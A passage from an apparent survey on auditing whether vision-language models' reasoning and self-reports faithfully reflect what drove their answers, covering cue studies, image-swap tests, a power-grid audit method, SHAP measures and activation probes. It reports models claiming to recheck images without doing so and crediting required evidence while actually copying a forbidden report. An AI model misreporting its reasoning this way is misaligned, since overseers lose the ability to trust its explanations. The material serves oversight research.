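In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) compared cues in text with cues in images. Their 100 questions asked which of two objects was closer to the camera. The textual cues were a suggested answer, asterisks around an option and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions. The cue pointed to the right answer in one version of each question and to the wrong answer in the other. When a model got only the first version right, the researchers checked whether its reasoning named the cue as a factor.

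Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, named the cues far more often than the other models, whose rates were close to zero. Even the models trained this way named textual cues more often than visual ones, and they almost never mentioned position or box thickness. Two further datasets show that rates also differ widely between visual cues. In one, models classified birds as water or land birds, and the background could mislead them. In the other, they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, and gender could mislead them. The 12 models named the background in 41% to 94% of cases and gender in at most 1%, so the gap between text and images doesn't fully explain which cues models name.

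Gender also had less influence, so reasoning that left it out may often have been accurate. Accuracy differed by at most 10 points between photographs where gender helped and those where it misled, compared with up to 64 points for the background. But o4-mini had similar gaps for both cues, 11 points for the background and 7 for gender, and it still named the background in 87% of cases and gender in none. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models name a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, reasoning is least likely to mention cues that seem unreasonable to rely on, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find.

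Some reasoning shows signs of a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they can serve as a warning. They were less common with visual cues, which makes reliance on those cues harder to detect from the text.

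### Claims to have checked the image again

Reasoning models often write that they will look at the image again. To test whether they do, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, made 800 pairs of similar images that call for different answers. In one pair, an angle measures 60° in the first diagram and 50° in the second. After a model had reasoned about the first image, the researchers added "Wait, let me check the figure again" to its reasoning, replaced the image with the second one, and let the model continue. The software processed the new image in full. In another version, the user asked for the check in a new message.

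| Model | Accuracy without a swap (%) | After the model's own "check" (%) | After the user's request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

All 15 open-weight models in the study lost 17.9 to 60.3 points of accuracy after their own "check". In the six direct comparisons, the thinking version lost 1.6 to 2.7 times as much as the ordinary one. The study's tables are inconsistent about which image the first column refers to, but this matters little because average accuracy on the two images differed by at most 6.3 points.

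The model often missed the swap even when Shi and colleagues used a completely unrelated image, so the similarity of the images does not explain the failure. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking noticed the change in only 35.6% of cases after writing that it would look again, compared with 98.3% after the user asked it to. The model could see the new image, but writing that it would look again did not reliably make it do so.

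Despite this result, the model may have used the first image by reading the angle correctly, writing it down and then working from its own text. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that removing the image late in the reasoning had much less effect than removing it early. A model's claim to have looked at the image again therefore adds little evidence that it did, even if it used the image at first.

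An auditor who swaps an image should therefore discard the old reasoning and let the model start again. Otherwise, the test measures only the image's direct effect on the answer and misses the effect the image has by changing the reasoning. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they kept more of the old reasoning, so an auditor who kept all of it could greatly underestimate the model's reliance on the image.

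Researchers do not know whether the strongest commercial models fail in the same way, because the interfaces do not let them insert text partway through a response. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 86.1% after a user's request and 88.5% without a swap, but this comparison tests only the easier condition.

### Using reasoning text in an audit

Reasoning text is most useful for deciding what to test. If it mentions the professor's opinion or the event name in a grid report, the auditor knows which words to remove. The auditor can also compare each stated observation with the image and check whether the answer follows from the steps. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) shows why checking the steps is useful. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences between pictures, but only 58.3% for the faithfulness of its reasoning about them.

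An auditor cannot tell from the written reasoning how much each input influenced the answer, which is what the audit compares with the required evidence. Counting references to each input would have given the wrong result for the model that followed the professor, since most of its reasoning was about the diagram. A model may also use an input it never mentions, so even if a grid model's reasoning leaves out the incident report, the auditor still has to alter the report and have the model reason again from the start.

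## Comparing requirement, self-report and behaviour

The auditor has three sets of weights for a task: the required evidence *g* from the contract, the model's self-reported reliance *s*, and the behavioural reliance *b* calculated from changes in its answers. Zhao and colleagues compare each pair by cosine similarity. Claimed alignment is cos(*s*, *g*), grounding is cos(*b*, *g*), and explanation fidelity is cos(*s*, *b*).

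### One case worked through

Suppose a model must name the event behind a disturbance. The contract gives the map a weight of 0.7, the measurements 0.3 and the incident report 0. The report names the event, a line fault, and it is right. The model also answers "line fault" and says that it relied 60% on the map and 40% on the measurements. The auditor then removes each input in turn. (All the numbers in this case are invented.)

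| Run | Probability of "line fault" | Change from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.90 | |
| Without the map | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Without the measurements | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Without the report | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The changes add up to 0.80, and dividing each by that total gives *b* = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The three similarities follow from *b*, *g* = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and *s* = (0.6, 0.4, 0).

| Comparison | Sum of products | Product of lengths | Similarity |
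|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report with requirement | 0.42 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.54 | 0.721 × 0.762 = 0.549 | 0.98 |
| Behaviour with requirement | 0.07 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.10 | 0.812 × 0.762 = 0.619 | 0.16 |
| Self-report with behaviour | 0.06 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.10 | 0.721 × 0.812 = 0.586 | 0.17 |

The model's account is almost what an engineer would want to hear, but its answer came mainly from the report. Zhao and colleagues call this an unsupported self-report. It is one of four diagnoses:

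| Diagnosis | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agreement | All three similarities are high | The model uses the map and measurements and says so |
| Unsupported self-report | Claimed alignment is high, grounding is low | The model copies the report but credits the map and measurements |
| Explanation mismatch | Grounding is high, explanation fidelity is low | The model uses the map and measurements but credits the report |
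| Shortcut or conflict use | Grounding is low, and the signed effects show what the wrong input did | The report supplies the right answer, or misleads the model |

The second and fourth diagnoses overlap. If the model in the worked case names a generator trip after the report is removed, the report had a positive signed effect, and the case also fits shortcut use. Zhao and colleagues do not say which diagnosis takes priority. An auditor could record both, since one concerns the model's account and the other its answer.

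The three similarities also constrain one another, because each is the cosine of an angle. In the worked case, the self-report lies about 10° from the requirement and the behaviour about 81° from it. The self-report and the behaviour must therefore be at least 70° apart, so their similarity cannot exceed 0.34. If claimed alignment is very high and grounding is very low, explanation fidelity must also be low. Explanation fidelity is most informative when grounding is high and the auditor wants to know whether the model described its behaviour correctly.

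### What a response needs to pass

A response passes the audit only if it meets four conditions:

- **Validity.** The software can read the model's output, and every intervention on the scenario is valid. A removal that also altered another input, or broke the physical consistency of the scenario, would not count.
- **Responsiveness.** The total response *r* exceeds its threshold, so the shares in *b* do not rest on negligible changes.
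- **Performance.** The task score *p* reaches a minimum.
- **Grounding.** The similarity between behaviour and requirement reaches a minimum.

The worked case meets the first two conditions if the threshold for *r* is below 0.80, and it meets the third because the answer is right. It fails the fourth unless the minimum is unreasonably low.

The rule contains no term for the self-report. Suppose a model's behaviour matches the requirement exactly, at (0.7, 0.3, 0), but its self-report gives weights of (0, 0.1, 0.9). The model's grounding is 1 and its explanation fidelity is 0.04, and it still passes. An engineer who believed the self-report might throw away a sound diagnosis. The method prescribes a correction for explanation mismatch, but only after a response fails, so a response whose only fault is a false self-report would never be corrected. If users will see the model's explanations,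 the rule needs a fifth condition that sets a minimum for explanation fidelity.

The performance condition also limits the rule to test cases, because the auditor needs the right answer to calculate *p*, and nobody knows it yet during a real incident. A control room can learn how often a model passed on past or simulated events, but it can't apply the full rule to an answer the model gives during a live one.

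Zhao and colleagues set the boundaries between "high" and "low" on a separate calibration set. They assign a diagnosis only if the confidence interval for the relevant similarity lies entirely on one side of its boundary. Otherwise they mark the case as ambiguous and collect more samples. If the boundary were 0.80, a grounding estimate of 0.84 with an interval from 0.81 to 0.87 would count as high. The same estimate with an interval from 0.78 to 0.90 would be ambiguous. The auditor would need a little over twice as much data to settle it, because the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

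An "ambiguous" result differs from an "inconclusive" one, which means the model hardly responded to any removal. More data can resolve an ambiguous case but won't help with a model that ignores all its inputs. The pass rule doesn't account for ambiguity. It compares only the estimate with the minimum, so a response of 0.81 passes and one of 0.79 fails, even if both intervals include the minimum.

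### The grid experiment

Zhao and colleagues tried the audit on two standard test networks, the IEEE 39-bus and 118-bus systems. A bus is a junction where lines, generators and loads connect. The five tasks were identifying a change in the network's layout, locating a bottleneck, classifying an event, checking whether the network could survive losing one component, and estimating the effect of congestion. The first four were marked right or wrong, and the fifth was given a score that fell as the numerical error grew.

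The researchers prepared five scenario families for each task on each network, 50 in total. Each family keeps the physical event fixed and varies the text across three conditions. In the aligned condition, the sources agree. In the shortcut condition, the report makes it possible to reach the answer without using the engineering evidence. In the conflict condition, the report contradicts that evidence. The researchers tested three models on every family in every condition, which gave 450 observations.

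The models were compressed versions of Qwen3 4B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Every Ministral 3 model can process images (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026, *Ministral 3*). Ollama's model library, which Zhao and colleagues cite for their models, labels Gemma 3 as a vision model but not Qwen3. This difference did not matter here because all three inputs were written records. However, Qwen3, though described as multimodal, was probably a text model choosing between sections of a document.

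The experiment took 2,606 model calls, which equals five for each observation plus four for each of the 89 cases that the researchers corrected and audited again. One run with all inputs and three removals account for four of the five, which would leave one sham edit per observation, although the method requires one with every intervention. This breakdown is an inference from the total. Zhao and colleagues report no results for the sham edits, so readers cannot tell how much the editing alone changed the answers.

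In the table, "stressed" combines the shortcut and conflict conditions. The last two columns give the signed effect of the report's text on the task score.

| Model and network | Task score, aligned → stressed | Grounding, aligned → stressed | Effect of shortcut text | Effect of conflicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 39-bus | 0.875 → 0.895 | 0.983 → 0.977 | +0.040 | −0.080 |
| Qwen3 4B, 118-bus | 0.880 → 0.900 | 0.960 → 0.966 | +0.093 | +0.053 |
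| Ministral 3 8B, 39-bus | 0.787 → 0.827 | 0.966 → 0.951 | +0.160 | +0.080 |
| Ministral 3 8B, 118-bus | 0.758 → 0.819 | 0.974 → 0.967 | +0.082 | −0.040 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 39-bus | 0.896 → 0.834 | 0.887 → 0.903 | 0.000 | +0.100 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 118-bus | 0.875 → 0.844 | 0.963 → 0.949 | 0.000 | +0.043 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's claimed alignment can exceed its behavioural grounding under stress. On the stressed cases where they could calculate both scores, claimed alignment was higher by an average of 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.036.

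The stress itself seems to have contributed little to the gap. Grounding differed by at most 0.016 between the aligned and stressed conditions, and in two of the six rows it was higher under stress. The researchers report the gap only for stressed cases, but a similar gap may well exist when all the sources agree.

Each signed effect of the text averages only 25 observations (five tasks with five families each), so on the right-or-wrong tasks a single answer moves the average by 0.04. Qwen's −0.080 with conflicting text on the smaller network amounts to two answers, and Ministral's +0.160 with shortcut text amounts to four. Gemma gained nothing from the shortcut text on either network.

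Four of the six effects of conflicting text are positive: models did slightly better with a report that contradicted the evidence than with no report. The contradictory reports may also have contained something useful, or the marker that replaced the missing report may have made the models perform worse. With so few answers, the effects could just as easily be due to chance.

### Detecting controlled failures

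The researchers also tested whether the pass rule catches failures in the controlled conditions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true failures caught and the share of sound cases passed, ranged from 0.869 to 0.943 across the three models. The share of sound cases passed, or specificity, ranged from 0.779 to 0.938, so the rule wrongly failed between 6% and 22% of them. The share of failures caught is twice the balanced accuracy minus the specificity. Combining the lowest balanced accuracy with the highest specificity shows that the rule caught at least about 80% of failures for every model.

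These figures are good, but it is unclear what they measure because Zhao and colleagues do not define which cases counted as true failures. The researchers cannot have counted every shortcut and conflict case. The rule marked 89 of those 300 cases as failures (16 for Qwen, 28 for Ministral and 45 for Gemma), and if all 300 had been true failures, balanced accuracy could not have exceeded 0.73 for any model.

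The true failures must therefore be a narrower group. If a wrong answer was enough to put a case in that group, the test is partly circular, since the pass rule also checks the answer. Wrong answers were common among the failed cases, whose average task score before correction was 0.452. The detection figures would be more convincing for cases where the answer was right but the evidence was wrong, which an accuracy score misses.

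### Why similarities near 1 are hard to read

Grounding in the experiment averages about 0.95. Whether that is close to perfect depends on the requirement, and Zhao and colleagues do not publish their reference weights.

The requirement in the worked case is (0.7, 0.3, 0). A model that places 10% of its reliance on the forbidden report and divides the rest correctly between the map and the measurements has a grounding of 0.99. At 20%, its grounding is still 0.95, and at 30% it is 0.87. The average in the experiment therefore equals the score a model would get on such a task if it placed a fifth of its reliance on an input it was not supposed to use.

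A harmless error can produce the same score. A model that ignores the report but places 0.53 of its reliance on the map and 0.47 on the measurements also scores 0.95. An engineer would hardly mind this second model but might refuse to use the first. No single similarity score can distinguish them, so an auditor should state the share of reliance on forbidden inputs separately.

A model that relies equally on all three inputs, and so does not distinguish good evidence from bad, scores far above zero. Its score depends only on how evenly the requirement is spread across those inputs.

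| Requirement | Grounding of a model that relies equally on all three inputs |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.76 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.82 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.94 |

Cancer researchers have met the same difficulty when using cosine similarity to compare mutational signatures, the characteristic patterns of DNA changes that different causes leave in a tumour. *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* defines a signature's "flatness" as its cosine similarity to a uniform pattern, the same calculation used for the table's second column. Koh, Zou and Nik-Zainal (2020), in *Mutational signatures*, warn that the measure works best for patterns with a few prominent peaks and less well for flat ones. They add that a similarity of 0.8 does not imply a high correlation, and that even 0.99 does not mean two patterns have the same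 cause.

Random patterns also score high. Bergstrom, Barnes and colleagues (2020) put the average similarity of two random non-negative vectors at 0.75 in *Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator*. Their comparisons used patterns with at least 1,536 entries, where the probability of reaching 0.85 by chance is below one in a million. High scores by chance are much more likely with only three inputs. If every way of dividing reliance among the three were equally likely, about 22% of the divisions would have a similarity of at least 0.90 to (0.7, 0.3, 0).

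One remedy is to judge each score against chance. *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* describes computing a p-value for a similarity by comparing it with those of random vectors, and an auditor could use this method to set a separate minimum score for each task. Another remedy is to subtract the baseline. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) makes a similar, text-only comparison between the words people marked as evidence and the words models said supported their answers. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa because kappa allows for agreement by chance, and the values for English film reviews were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The same correction for grounding would be (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which turns a grounding score of 0.95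 into 0.79 when the baseline is 0.76.

Because the scale is compressed, even a small gap near the top may also matter to an operator. On the smaller network, Ministral's claimed alignment was 0.994 and its grounding 0.951. If the requirement were (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the only error were misplaced reliance on the report, those scores would correspond to a stated reliance on the report of 8% and an actual reliance of 20%. This is only an illustration, since the real weights are unknown.

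### Thresholds that suit the task

Using the same minimum score for every task would be unfair because the highest possible score can depend on the task's requirement. When an auditor can see only the model's chosen answer, each removal either changes the answer or does not. In a single scenario, the weight in *b* can then be all on one input, split equally between two, or split equally among three. A model can score 1 against a requirement of (1, 0, 0), but at most 0.93 against (0.7, 0.3, 0), by changing its answer when either the map or the measurements are removed. A minimum of 0.95 would fail every response scored against the second requirement, however well the model used the evidence. Answer probabilities or repeated runs remove this limit because they allow intermediate weights.

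Zhao and colleagues freeze their thresholds before testing, but they don't publish the values or show how slightly different ones would change the verdicts. Testing models whose reliance on each input is already known, like the digit classifiers that Hasić and colleagues trained, would give a firmer basis for the thresholds, because an auditor could check which values best separate models that use the right input from those that don't.

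### Small samples and missing outputs

Five families per task and network are too few to say much about any one task. If a model answers all five correctly, resampling those five always gives a perfect score, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which allows for small samples, would run from 57% to 100%.

The study's intervals are bootstrapped from 2,000 resamples of the families within each task. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested bootstrap and other interval methods on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With small samples, both bootstrap intervals and the usual intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true score less often than they should. On 100 questions, nominal 95% normal-based intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals did better, including when the questions came in related groups.

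Related observations are also a problem here, since all 450 come from only 50 physical events. Resampling whole families accounts for this, but it cannot make up for the lack of variety in five examples. Zhao and colleagues point out that the intervals also do not cover differences between models. The intervals describe these three models and would not necessarily hold for a fourth.

Another weakness is that only 133 of Gemma's 150 observations (88.7%) had a complete set of valid runs, while Qwen and Ministral had no gaps. The missing cases may be harder than the others. Gemma's grounding on stressed cases averages about 0.93, but if the missing cases had a grounding of zero and were spread evenly over the conditions, the average would drop to about 0.82. That is a worst case, but the possible drop is large enough to rule out a fine comparison between Gemma and the other two models.

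### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported finding is that all three models depended on the map and the measurements. When the sources agreed, removing the map lowered the task score by at least 0.435 in every combination of model and network. Removing the measurements lowered it by at least 0.358, equivalent to about nine answers on 25 observations. These effects are too large to be explained by small samples or the choice of similarity measure, but without sham results, part of them may come from the editing.

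The gap between claimed alignment and grounding probably holds too, at least in direction. Resampling within groups of five makes intervals about 11% too narrow on average, and widening this one accordingly gives roughly 0.010 to 0.038, which still excludes zero. On the driving questions that Javadov and colleagues used, stated reliance matched the annotated evidence more closely than behaviour did in seven of ten models, with intervals that excluded zero. No model showed the reverse with an interval that excluded zero. Because behaviour often matched both sets of cameras, these results support only the direction of the gap.

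The experiment does not show that models often give unsupported self-reports, because Zhao and colleagues report neither counts for the four diagnoses nor an average for explanation fidelity. However, the angles implied by Ministral's claimed alignment (0.994) and grounding (0.951) on the smaller network mean that its explanation fidelity there must have averaged at least 0.91. The typical case was therefore very different from the worked example, and any severe mismatches were exceptions that are not visible in the averages.

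The scores show that an auditor can carry out the comparison on small models without access to their internal workings, and that the pass rule responds to most of the failures the researchers defined. They don't establish a ranking of the models or a level of grounding that would be safe in a control room. A harder test would use cases where the report is likely to sway the model. It would also require publishing the reference weights and counting how often each diagnosis is correct.

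## What input-output tests reveal about the model's internal process

An audit can show that a model's answers depend on the map and the measurements, and that its self-report matches. It doesn't follow that the report describes how the model reached its answer. The objection runs as follows:

1. The auditor observes only the model's inputs and outputs.
2. Different internal processes can produce the same outputs.
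3. Agreement between self-report and behaviour therefore establishes consistency, but not which process produced the answer.

The first premise is true of the grid audit by design. The second has some direct support from *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found that models locate objects in a picture by one of two internal routes, either directly from the image positions or through the text positions, depending on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues accept the conclusion, describing behavioural reliance as dependence under a particular intervention, "not as identification of the model's latent causal mechanism".

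Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, apply the argument to faithfulness tests in general. They say consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the parts of a model that produce its explanation might not even share parameters with the parts that produce its answer. A model that passes a test might also still contradict itself on an edit that nobody has tried.

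In a comparison of existing tests on the same 11 text-only models, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed on one dataset ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, hardly ever changed its answers on that dataset, so it scored 100% on tests that count an unchanged answer as a pass and 0% on tests that require the answer to change. The tests therefore don't all measure the same property, though one of them may still measure faithfulness. The grid audit would mark a model like GPT-2 as inconclusive because it requires a minimum response before assigning any reliance.

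### Predicting what the model will do next

One reply is that users of an audit mainly need to know how the model will behave when its inputs change. An operator, for example, wants to know whether the model will still identify the fault when the incident report is wrong. If the audit predicts that correctly, the operator has little reason to care whether the answer and the explanation share parameters.

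Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build this idea into their definition: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In their test, a model classifies a record, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the record, the answer and another real record that differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the new record, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is

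(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

An increase from 70% to 80% would give a gain of 33%, because the explanation removes a third of the errors.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of records and five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. But 5% to 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve.

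A useful explanation might be only a sensible guess about the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. This suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the predictive value doesn't depend on it.

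These results come from text-only tasks, and Mayne and colleagues point out that an average is weak evidence about the worst case. The original objection still applies to rare behaviour. If a model switches to copying the report in one scenario out of a thousand, an auditor who tests 50 random scenarios, the number of physical events in the grid study, has a 95% chance of missing it. Evidence about the internal process could in principle reveal such a switch before any test case triggers it.

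### Measuring the contribution of each word and image patch

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measures are more detailed than a comparison of answers. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), they apply two of them to vision-language models. MM-SHAP estimates how much text and image each contribute to an output:

1. Divide the image into patches, about as many as there are text tokens in the prompt.
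2. Mask random combinations of tokens and patches, and record how the probability of each output token changes. This gives every token and patch a Shapley value, its average contribution across the combinations.
3. For each output token, divide these values by the sum of their absolute sizes. Then average the results over the whole output.
4. Ignore the signs, add up the averages for text and for image, and express each as a share of the total.

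CC-SHAP computes the signed averages from step 3 once for the answer and once for the explanation, then takes the cosine similarity of the two sets. Contributions can be negative, so the score runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two words and one image patch. Their contributions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the answer, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the explanation. The text's share of the total contribution falls from 80% for the answer to 40% for the explanation. CC-SHAP, the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, is 0.28/0.44, or 0.64.

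The table gives results for four 7-billion-parameter models on 100 questions about everyday pictures. The image's share is the remainder after the text share. An "explanation" is written after the answer, and "reasoning" is a chain of thought written before it.

| Model | Text share, answer (%) | Text share, explanation (%) | Text share, reasoning (%) | CC-SHAP, explanation | CC-SHAP, reasoning |
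|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

In all four models, the image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it inconsistent for a model to hardly use the image when answering but use it to justify the answer. The difference may be harmless, though, because an explanation usually describes things in the image, and a model needs the image to write that description even if a single detail was enough for the answer.

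The high text shares don't show that most of the evidence came from text, because the text includes the question, and masking the question removes the task itself. MM-SHAP may also favour text, as it did on the digit classifiers that Hasić and colleagues trained. Step 3 averages signed values, so a patch that makes one word more likely and another less likely can appear to contribute nothing. This affects long explanations more than one-word answers.

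Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP "edit-free" because nobody has to write a misleading hint or insert a phrase. But its Shapley values still come from masking parts of the input and observing the output. For a prompt with 36 text tokens and 36 image patches, the usual sampling rule gives 145 masking combinations. The method needs output probabilities but doesn't examine internal activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. The objection to input-output tests therefore applies to CC-SHAP too, and Parcalabescu and Frank concede that such measures "do not reach too deeply into a model's internals".

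### Degrading text and images inside the model

Researchers can also move the intervention inside the model. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, ran 2,000 photographs through each of seven open-weight models and sorted the resulting internal vectors into 256 clusters for text and 256 for images. During a test, they replaced each token's vector with the centre of its nearest cluster, its centroid. This keeps the general type of content at that position but removes the finer differences. With *x* as the original vector and *μ* as the nearest centroid, the replacement is

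*x*′ = *μ* + *α*(*x* − *μ*)

Setting *α* to 0 removes all the detail, while 1 leaves the vector unchanged.

On six visual tasks, such as counting objects and comparing depths, replacing the text vectors lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points, compared with 6.5 points for replacing the image vectors. Replacing the text vectors lowered accuracy more in every model, by a factor of 1.5 to 34.

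The replaced text included the question, the instructions and the answer options, so the results do not show that the models relied four times as heavily on language as on visual evidence. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, replacing the text reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 85.7% to 50.0%, the score expected from guessing, while replacing the image left it at 85.8%. A model that cannot read the question would score about 50% however well it used the image.

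The comparison also depends on the layer at which each input is replaced. Paruchuri and colleagues replaced text at layer 12 and images at layer 16. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found that replacing images lowered performance by 22 points at the output of the vision encoder but only 2 points at layer 16, and that this effect shrank between layers 12 and 16. They therefore replaced text before a large change in the model's sensitivity to image detail, and images after it. By layer 16, the model may already have moved the information it needed from the image positions to the text positions, so a small loss there doesn't show that it made little use of the image.

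Paruchuri and colleagues present the gap as relative dependence, not as proof that language suppresses vision. Their method shows when a model is sensitive to each kind of detail, which deleting a whole image can't show. It still establishes dependence by changing the input and measuring the output.

### Detecting mirages in a model's activations

*Mirage Probes* leaves the activations unchanged and tries to detect from them whether an answer to a question with an image is a mirage in disguise. The answer alone doesn't show this, so the researchers created a behavioural label by running each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers matched and were similarly worded, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer.

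They also rephrased each question four times. Sometimes one phrasing produced a mirage-like response and another did not, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. On these pairs, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of the mirage label from the activations *h*:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a probability. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier using only the words of the response. Guessing would score about 50% on the probe tests.

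| Model | Benchmark | Probe on activations (%) | Classifier on words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 45.5 |

The activations seem to contain information that the wording does not, most clearly on VQA-RAD. The gaps of 1.3 and 3.0 points are weak evidence, since each test set had at most 100 examples. Another probe reached 97.4% and 96.0% on VQA-RAD using the difference between a model's activations with and without the image. These results are weaker than they look because the run without the image also determined the label, so the probe may largely be detecting that the model declined in that run.

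The labels limit all of these results. A model could read an X-ray carefully and still give the same answer without it, and the rule would label its response mirage-like. A probe trained on such labels can't determine whether the model used the image, which the behavioural comparison also left unclear.

*Mirage Probes* suggests that two processes produce mirages. The model either answers from patterns in the text, or builds a false image internally and answers as though it had seen it. The researchers expected the second process on VQA-RAD, where a separate model judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like responses needed an image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

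They also measured how much the question text helps Ovis2.5-2B find the correct answer *a*:

PHI = log *p*(*a* | question) − log *p*(*a* | "What is the answer?")

The average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Text made the correct answer less likely on VQA-RAD, which the researchers take as a sign that its mirages come from invented images. But PHI is based only on the correct answer, so a model with a strong bias toward answering "no" would also score badly on questions whose answer is "yes", without inventing an image. The researchers call the distinction a hypothesis and recommend testing it by intervening on the activations.

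An intervention is necessary because a signal that researchers can decode may not affect the answer. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers injected the internal signal for a visual concept while a model processed a blank white image. The signal became very strong inside the model, but the concept did not appear in its output.

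### Visual evidence that models encode but do not reliably use

When a model gives a wrong answer about a picture, it may have lost the relevant detail, or kept it but failed to use it. These two causes are hard to distinguish with an input-output test such as the X-ray swaps.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lose visual detail by trying to reconstruct pictures from the models' activations. They used altered pictures of animals, some with the wrong number of legs, on which three models had answered almost every question incorrectly. They passed the final-layer activations at the image positions to an image generator, and people who viewed the reconstructions found the altered number in 93.4% to 97.8% of them. The generator had been trained only on ordinary photographs, so the unusual number must have come from the activations.

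Reconstructing a detail from the final layer's output at the image positions is good evidence that the detail survived, but not that the model used it. In a standard language model, attention operates within the layers, and no later step uses the final layer's output at those positions. The reconstruction does show that the information passed through them, so attention could have carried it to the answer before the final layer's output.

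Activation patching tests whether an internal component affects the answer. In the usual procedure, described in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers run a model normally, run it again with noise in place of the image information, and then repeat the noisy run with one component restored to its normal value. In each run, they measure how far the model favours the correct answer over a wrong one. If that margin is 4 in the normal run, 0 in the noisy run and 3 with the component restored, the component recovers three quarters of the margin.

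Patching experiments also need controls. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), which studied spatial information in ten models, used two: patching in information about the wrong direction, and patching positions that didn't correspond to the object. Both had almost no effect on the answers, so the real patch didn't change them merely by disrupting the model's processing.

Li and colleagues adapted patching to study conflicts between a picture and prior knowledge. One of their pictures shows the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. A model told to consider only the image should answer "desert", and a model told to ignore it should answer "cityscape". The researchers copied activations from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In all six models, doing this in a limited band of layers shifted the answer towards the other source. They used fine-tuned copies of the models because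 the originals followed both instructions too rarely.

Finally, they looked for a single direction in the activations that controls the choice. If *u* is a vector of length one in that direction, steering replaces an activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *cu*

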